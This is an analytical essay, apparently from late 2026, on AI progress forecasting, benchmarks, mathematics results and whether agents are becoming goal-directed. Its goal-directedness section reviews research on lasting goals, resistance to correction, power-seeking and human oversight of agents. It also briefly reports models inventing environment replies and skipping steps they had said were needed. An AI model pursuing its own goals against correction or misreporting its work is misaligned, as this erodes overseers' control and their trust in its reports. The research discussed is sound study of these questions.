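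Freelance work shows faster progress. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real projects in fields such as animation, architecture and audio production. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which is hard to explain as progress in coding alone. That score is still lower than METR's software results would suggest. Half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than 11 hours. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about that of GPT-6 Astra, should complete roughly three quarters of 11-hour software tasks, assuming its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as is usual.

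### Earlier claims that something was impossible

Critics have sometimes made predictions specific enough to test. On a podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave the example of someone pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves with the table, but LeCun thought that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months later, could answer such questions. Text evidently contains more indirect information about the physical world than LeCun expected, though answering these questions is much easier than doing a physical task such as clearing a table.

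LeCun's best-known mathematical argument dates from 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some probability *e* of being a mistake that takes the answer off course. If the mistakes are independent and the model can't recover from them, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, its chance of making no errors is 37% over 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 over 10,000 tokens. The 2024 essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* argues that this calculation fails once a model interacts with the world. For example, a model that runs its code sees the error message and can fix the mistake. This argument has held up well. Agents now work for days, although the calculation implies that almost every long run should fail.

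GPT-3 solved none of Chollet's ARC puzzles in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o still solved only about 5%. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 that used a great deal of computing power scored 88%. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. Because o3 reasoned at length before answering, the result supported his claim that pretraining alone wouldn't solve the puzzles, but it also showed how quickly developers could add what was missing. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025, models scored under 5% at first, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% in February 2026.

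Chollet's foundation then released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a set of small games without instructions in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, but the best models scored less than 1%. Those scores predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show what the newest systems can do. Chollet has proposed a more lasting test, under which AI counts as AGI once people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 showed that people could still invent such tasks in March 2026.

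In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that making language models larger would not by itself lead to AGI. Later developments partly supported this claim, because most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 did not come from better pretraining. But anyone who took the argument as a forecast of slower progress would have been wrong.

### Mathematics in 2026

Models have improved most at mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though some may have been easy problems nobody had tried, and some had similar solutions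 in the literature.

Around the same time, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In the autumn, an OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed on 20 November. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A version posted five days after the original was 76,000 lines long.

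The proof is a counterexample to the argument about accumulating errors. To have an even chance of writing 17 million correct lines without corrections, a writer would have to average fewer than one mistake in about 24 million lines. Claude didn't need that accuracy, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. The proof also refutes the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already found.

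The proof is weaker evidence about the other supposed gaps. Bernhard Riemann had supplied the question, and a computer could check the answer. Alpöge also guided the approach, and in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Claude pulled far ahead only near the end. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent concepts that others build on, and it can take decades to learn whether a concept was a good one. In a June interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, discussed how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Developers can't use a reward that arrives that late for reinforcement learning.

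### Tasks that require judgement

METR included tasks of this harder-to-check kind in its November 2026 update. One task, Newsroom America reports, was to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's own researchers scored the AI-designed evaluations and considered none of them useful. Models have still improved at such tasks. METR rated their work "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and rates that of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", so the bar must be lower than actual usefulness. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

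In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset it listed in September among its five tests of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes it as 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on several qualities, including centrality (how important the point under attack is to the text), strength (how successful the attack is) and "dead weight" (the part of the critique that does nothing to criticise the text).

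A model reads the text and the critique and gives its own ratings between 0 and 1. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for its error. When the expert considers the critique reasonably clear, the error is:

0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

Each Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the expert's. Suppose the expert gives a critique 0.8 overall, 0.9 for centrality and 0.8 for strength. A model gives it 0.5 overall and 0.4 for strength, and agrees with the expert on everything else. The overall ratings differ by 0.3, and the products of centrality and strength (0.72 and 0.36) differ by 0.36. The error is therefore 0.15 + 0.072, or about 0.22. For an unclear critique, only the overall rating and clarity count, each with half the weight.

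The dataset measures agreement with particular experts, so a model can lose points for a reasonable difference of opinion. Models' scores were also well in line with their general capabilities. If philosophical judgement depended on an ingredient that all current models lacked, more capable models should have scored little better. At least for this kind of judgement, current models seem more likely to be behind than to be missing a necessary ingredient.

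Agents have also made poor choices in practical research. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. By the autumn, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 substantially better than another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

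Even within one company, AI agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

Naam uses such internal data to argue that benchmark gains don't carry over to real work. Naam's ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's work with an estimate for the best model anywhere, and the same comparison for Google gives 177. When Naam compares the same models on benchmarks and at work, the estimated 80% horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These gaps are still large, but they may partly reflect impossible tasks, an objection Naam also discusses. Benchmark designers normally make sure that someone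 can complete each task, while an employee may ask an agent for something that can't be done. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon, however capable it is.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the kind of task matters more than its length. Naam's central estimate implies that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR usually finds that the task length at which agents succeed half the time is five times as long, which would be about an hour here. At that level, agents should complete only about 28% of three-hour tasks, but they completed 46% of tasks of roughly that length. The two figures may come from different months, but together they suggest that agents fail at some short tasks and succeed at many long ones.

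### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel had been one of the best-known defenders of the view that models lack an essential ability to learn, and earlier in 2026 would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

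The rise of AI in mathematics was a major reason. Patel accepts that progress there has come mostly on problems with a clear test of success, such as finding a counterexample. Ord raises this as an objection, and sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

Patel then argues that AI research needs such abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want to know what makes models better, even if no one understands why. An AI that patiently tests thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Other researchers had already studied attention,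 the mechanism it relies on, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

This example relies on hindsight. In 2015 a researcher would have faced many plausible combinations of ideas without knowing which would work. AI could try far more of them than people can. But testing a training method takes computing power and may require a large model, whereas Lean can check a proof with little computation. The analogy with mathematics is therefore strongest for ideas whose value shows up in small experiments.

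In the later discussion of objections, Patel still holds that models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive at work, and that it is wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. But Patel now expects AI systems that excel at research to supply those abilities soon. If so, LeCun and Sutton could be right about what is missing but wrong about how long it will take to arrive. That expectation would be wrong if good AI research itself depends on the missing abilities, for example because choosing a research direction requires the judgement that METR found weak.

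### Whether gains on verifiable tasks carry over

Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, so full generality may depend on whether the skills models learn from those tasks transfer to other work. Comparing successive models can't settle this, because developers change many things from one model to the next. A better experiment would be to train one model on verifiable tasks alone and then test it on other kinds of tasks.

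For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, in two ways. When trained with reinforcement learning, the model generally kept or improved its abilities in other subjects. When trained to imitate worked solutions, it often became worse at other subjects. So abilities can transfer between subjects, depending on the training method. But most of the tests in other subjects also had answers that a program could check. It would be much more informative to repeat the experiment with people judging the results, on tasks such as planning a research project.

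Another approach is to measure the lag between verifiable tasks and tasks that people have to judge. Suppose models now reach a given standard in judgement two years after they reach it in coding. If the lag stays at two years, both abilities are advancing at the same pace, and judgement will reach each later standard two years after coding does. If the lag grows by a year every year, judgement has stopped improving. Time horizons can be compared in the same way. If the horizon for one kind of work is 40 times as long as for another, and both double every four months, the ratio stays at 40. If the shorter one doubles only every 17 months, the ratio grows to almost 1,000 in two years.

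The existing results are mixed. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, scores rose about as dramatically as on many coding benchmarks. Its freelance projects come with a clear brief, however, so success at them doesn't show that a model can decide what is worth doing. METR's ratings for evaluation design also improved within a year, but Naam found that the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work widened between June and October. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. These results make a complete failure to transfer unlikely, but they are too few to show that judgement will keep pace.

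Erdil predicts that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027, which would test whether it can learn in unfamiliar settings. The test would be most convincing if the games were released after the model was trained and the model used no software made specially for them. Players can usually tell whether they are winning a game, so games would not test judgement as METR's evaluation-design task does. A result on that task would be convincing if METR's researchers used AI-designed evaluations in their own work and found a year later that they had been worth using.

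## Whether systems have become more goal-directed or only more capable

Another part of the argument for extrapolating the trend is that AI systems have become much more goal-directed. The main evidence is that they now finish far longer tasks, but this has at least three other explanations.

A system can complete more tasks without being more goal-directed. It may be more skilled, since a model that makes fewer mistakes at each step will finish more tasks even if it is no more inclined to check its work or try again after a setback. The persistence may also come from the software around the model, which can keep a list of remaining jobs, restart the model whenever it stops and run tests after every change. Finally, someone may have prescribed the steps. A payroll program carries out thousands of operations in the right order every month, but it can't find another way to pay people if the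 bank rejects a transfer.

The software around the model matters less if the question is about whole systems, because a model that gives up easily is still part of a goal-directed system when a program keeps restarting it. Skill and prescribed steps are harder to rule out as explanations for apparently goal-directed behavior, and the best evidence is what a system does when something goes wrong. The evidence from Kwa and colleagues' comparison of failed attempts is mixed, since o1 was better than GPT-4 at correcting course but gave up too early more often, though its tasks were harder.

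### Assigned goals and lasting goals

AI systems clearly pursue assigned goals, which come from an instruction and end with the task. A system has goals of its own if it favours the same outcomes across many tasks and acts to bring them about without being told to. A taxi driver has both kinds of goal. Taking a passenger where they ask to go is an assigned goal, while earning a living is the driver's own goal and lasts from one passenger to the next.

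Progress in pursuing assigned goals doesn't imply progress toward having lasting goals, or vice versa. An agent could become excellent at month-long assignments and have no preference about its next one. How much human work AI can take over depends mostly on how well it pursues assigned goals. Fears that AI will resist correction or seek power depend more on whether it has lasting goals, although a system could also do harm by pursuing an assigned goal too single-mindedly.

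### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it can go left or right. The method has four steps:

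1. Choose a decision and an outcome it might aim at. Here these are the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Assume a goal, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each possible rate of success, work out the most random behaviour that achieves it. This allows for clumsy mice as well as perfect ones.
4. Find which of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss.

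Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the score is the average gain in log-probability over the coin toss:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

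MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on simulated agents in a small grid. When they enlarged the target area, the agents' goal-directedness scores for reaching it fell, even though they still behaved optimally. Many kinds of behaviour reach an easy target by chance, so reaching it is weak evidence of a goal.

The method is hard to apply to language models. It requires running many alternative behaviours in the same environment, and the result depends on which outcome the researcher chooses. If the outcome is the model's own text, any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gets the maximum score, because the "goal" of writing that text predicts it perfectly. The score also doesn't separate effort from skill. A mouse that tries its best to reach the cheese but confuses left and right a fifth of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that is only weakly motivated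 to reach it.

### What a model does compared with what it could do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its skills would allow − random result)

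A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its skills, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the error. With five blocks, choosing two at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and always choosing the tallest two gives 17.5. The table shows two invented models:

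| | Random choice | Height its skills would allow | Height it builds | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1.0 |
| Model B | 15.0 cm | 17.0 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.6 |

Model B builds taller towers but is less goal-directed, because it uses only 60% of the advantage that its skills would give it.

To find out how well a model's skills would let it perform, the researchers first had it only estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which a simulated builder made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They did the same for three other tasks that used more sub-skills. The second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The third also required building the towers, while one action in five failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes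 appeared. The fourth added the noisy measurements.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

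In practice too, greater skill did not always mean greater goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score captures a fairly general trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell far short of what its skills would allow. The length of the conversation was not the main cause of the shortfall, since models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time.

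The method assumes that a model can work out how the sub-skills fit together. If it can't, poor planning will look like a lack of effort. Judging from the logs, this seems to have rarely been a problem here, but it could be in a week-long software project, where dividing up the work is much of the difficulty. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies, so the results don't cover the kind of model behind most of the later progress.

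The measure covers only assigned goals. Developers also train models to be helpful and sometimes to finish quickly or keep answers short, and these tendencies can compete with an instruction to be precise. A model that stops measuring early may be following its training rather than failing to be goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method that could help distinguish these two explanations. The method changes the environment in controlled ways, gives agents several goals at once, and examines the network's internal representations.

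### Profiles of whole systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems separately on four properties: generality, goal complexity, autonomy (how far a system acts without outside direction) and efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings). Efficacy depends partly on where the system acts, so a system with limited powers in the physical world gets the same efficacy grade as one with moderate powers that has to work through people.

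| System | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 |

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of AI systems, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity each rose by one level between ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while generality stayed the same. Part of that change came from tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on the software around it and what it can access. The profiles therefore describe the systems people use, but they don't show whether the underlying models have changed. They are also expert judgements on a coarse scale, so a rise from 3 to 4 may not be as large as one from 2 to 3.

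Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by how long a task takes people. On that view, METR's time horizon measures goal complexity, but it doesn't show how much of its ability a system uses to pursue the goal.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

Tests for lasting goals usually start with preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a model in which every outcome *x* has an average value μ and some random variation σ:

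P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the difference in value between two outcomes into the probability that the model should choose the higher-valued one. If the outcomes have values of 1 and 0, and each has a variance (σ²) of 0.5, that probability is 84%. If this formula predicts the model's answers well, a single ranking of outcomes can summarise them.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had firmer preferences and fewer preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. They concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

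Other researchers doubt that a single ranking is enough to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a stricter requirement. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, and its inconsistencies are only random noise around one ranking, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Models broke this rule, which suggests that they switch between several rankings. A model could break it and still produce very few cycles, because the rule concerns how often the model chooses each option, not just which one it chooses more often.

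*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with amounts of money. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers were too inconsistent for one set of values to reproduce them. However, the models were judging another person's preferences, so the result is weaker evidence about their own.

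The trend with size also has a less dramatic explanation. Larger models answer most kinds of questions more consistently, including questions about geography, and they know more about what people generally consider good. They could therefore rank outcomes consistently without any tendency to bring about the better ones.

### Whether preferences affect how models work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first ranked the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over outcomes such as political policies and saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so the models' preferences looked very consistent.

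The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, the model had ranked that outcome highly, and in the other it had ranked it low. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt:

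| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models didn't do better work for outcomes they had said they preferred, even though they were capable of it, since asking for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

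The models did worse work when winning the competition would fund something harmful, so the stated consequences had some effect. This counts against the objection that the models didn't take the competition seriously. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Models seem to have some lasting tendencies that affect their work even without instructions, but these come from training against harm and don't extend to the whole ranking.

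Preferences inferred from actions may be more useful. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than the preferences the models stated. However, they were trade-offs within particular tasks, and a consistent trade-off between two kinds of error in one task is much narrower than a goal that a system pursues everywhere.

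### Whether longer reasoning makes errors less coherent

If a system reliably pursues the wrong goal, its errors should all point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of AI models do. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. Here is how it works for four answers to a question whose correct answer is 10:

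| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 12, 12, 14 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 6, 8, 12, 14 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The questions came from science and general knowledge tests, software repair tasks and a set of questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

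Errors were less coherent on questions that took models longer to reason about. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones but similar accuracy. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4.

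The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved faster at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

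Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their measure, the share of error that comes from variance, has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. Suppose a new model cuts bias² from 20 to 1 and variance from 20 to 4. Its total error falls from 40 to 5 and its answers vary much less, yet its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. A co-author of the study accepted part of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

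The objection is right that the measure describes only errors, so it doesn't show how steadily a model pursues its goal when it succeeds. A model can complete more and longer tasks while its remaining failures become more random. That pattern would still be useful to know about, because it would suggest that models fail at long assignments more often by losing track of the goal than by pursuing a different one. However, all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and none could do the week-long tasks that GPT-6 Astra can.

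### How long people let agents work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best data on agents outside the laboratory. It measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

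The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that much of it came from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users, so they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

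Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also stopped to ask questions more often when tasks were complex. Stopping shortens the time it works alone, but asking which of two designs the user wants may be more likely to achieve the user's goal than guessing. A faster model also needs less time for the same work, so time spent unattended is not a reliable measure of goal-directedness.

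These figures are a poor basis for a forecast. If the growth up to early January had continued, the longest stretches would have reached almost an hour by mid-February. Instead they had fallen to about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the likely reasons are that the number of users had doubled and that people had returned from holiday projects to more closely defined work.

Later data provide clearer evidence of wider use of agents than of longer runs. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. By November, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 could work for days, but an example of what one model can do doesn't show how long agents usually run.

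### Whether tools turn into agents

People disagreed about whether AI would become more agent-like long before these systems existed. Some proposed building only "tool AIs", which give people information and leave decisions to them. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete such tools for two reasons. Agents are worth more, because waiting for a person to approve each action is slow and expensive. They can also become more intelligent, because reinforcement learning can teach a system which information to look for, what to calculate next and when to stop. Branwen therefore expected agents to be better even at answering questions.

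Eric Drexler took the other side in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that AI could become able to do practically any task without any single system pursuing broad, long-term goals. The ability would come from many services, each with a limited task, time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. People could combine these services as needed, so a general agent would add little.

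Branwen's second reason has held up especially well. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning to choose their own intermediate steps, and this made them much better at mathematics and science questions that require no action in the world. The commercial reason also looks sound, since the leading companies all sell agents. But people remain more involved than the argument might suggest. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents built by customers, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were less involved in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in simple ones (87%), as Branwen's argument would predict, because approving every step is impractical when there are many.

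Drexler was less accurate about how developers would achieve breadth. They trained a few general models that can write software, translate and analyse data, instead of building a separate system for each service. But broad ability has not so far required lasting goals. People mostly use these models in the way Drexler described, for assignments that have a defined task and a budget and end when the task is done. Even a system with hundreds of subagents divides a project into limited jobs.

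However, the distinction is becoming less clear. Anthropic's sample included agents that monitored systems continuously or traded cryptocurrency for profit, though some of this activity may have been simulated. The goal of making money by trading has no natural end. An agent that pursued it for years and chose its own subgoals would behave much like a system with a lasting goal, even though a person had assigned that goal.

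Both sides of the Hot Mess dispute agree that whether systems become more goal-directed depends on what developers try to build. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models don't become good at pursuing goals without considerable effort. RobertM replies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are making that effort because they want systems that can reliably solve hard problems over long periods. The developers' effort is a good reason to expect systems to get better at pursuing assigned goals, as long as customers will pay for it. It is a much weaker reason to expect systems to keep goals from one assignment to the next, since few customers are asking for that.

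### Whether there is a trend to extrapolate

Goal-directedness has no trend line comparable to METR's for time horizons. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models once, MacDermott and colleagues applied their measure to simple simulated agents, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems. Mazeika and colleagues found a trend, but it relates the consistency of models' stated preferences to their capability instead of their release date. That consistency also turned out to be a poor guide to behaviour.

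Even a good series of goal-directedness measurements would look different from the time-horizon trend, because time horizons can keep doubling while Everitt and colleagues' score can't meaningfully rise above 1. A model could go from one-hour to 40-hour tasks and still score 0.8 if its skills and results improved together. Its behaviour would be organised around a goal for much longer, but it would use no greater share of its ability than before.

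It is still unclear whether AI systems have become more goal-directed or only more capable, but researchers could find out with existing methods. They would need to give successive models the same long projects, run them with the same surrounding software, and test the necessary sub-skills separately. They could then introduce setbacks, such as a missing file or a test that gives the wrong result, and record whether each model detected the problem, worked around it and returned to the original goal. To test for lasting goals, they would also have to change the assignment and see which of each model's choices stayed the same.

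## What the measures of capability can and cannot show about the rate of progress

There is no trend line for goal-directedness, but forecasters use several for general capability to say how fast AI is improving. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that none of them can support such claims, because no measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in capability. A forecaster needs such a scale to say that progress has doubled in speed or slowed.

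### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Someone who touches three cups of tea can rank them as cold, warm and hot without knowing which gap is larger. An interval scale also has equal steps. On a Celsius thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. Saying how many times hotter one thing is than another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, so the second is about 3.5% hotter.

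The ratio between two pupils' test scores doesn't show how much better one is at mathematics, because it depends on how hard the test is. If they score 6 and 4 out of 10, the first pupil's score is 50% higher. On a harder test they might score 3 and 1, and the first pupil's score would be three times the second's.

Lewis describes two steps at which the sizes of gaps can get lost, from the score to the ability being tested and from that ability to what people care about. Order is usually preserved through both, because better pupils tend to score higher, but sizes are preserved only if both relationships are almost exact. For an autopilot, improving from 99% to 99.99% may be nearly all that matters, while for a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, the first 1% may matter more than anything after it.

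Chess ratings come closer to a real scale because they describe the odds of winning, and skill at chess is mostly the ability to win games. Benchmarks allow a similar calculation. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, twice those of a model that answers a third. However, these odds describe only success on the test itself, so a model that beats another at coding contests 999 times out of 1,000 is not necessarily a thousand times better at software engineering.

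### How the ECI sets the size of its steps

Most models have taken only a minority of the roughly 50 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so Epoch AI uses a formula to put them on one scale. Lewis gives it as:

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. α is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve, and σ is the logistic function that METR also uses. A program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores. If α is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, 73% when its capability is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above.

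The formula therefore treats an improvement from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88%. That equality comes from the logistic curve, and other curves give other step sizes. Suppose a company releases four models a year apart and tests them on one benchmark. The table shows their capability under three different curves, with the first step set to 1 in each case:

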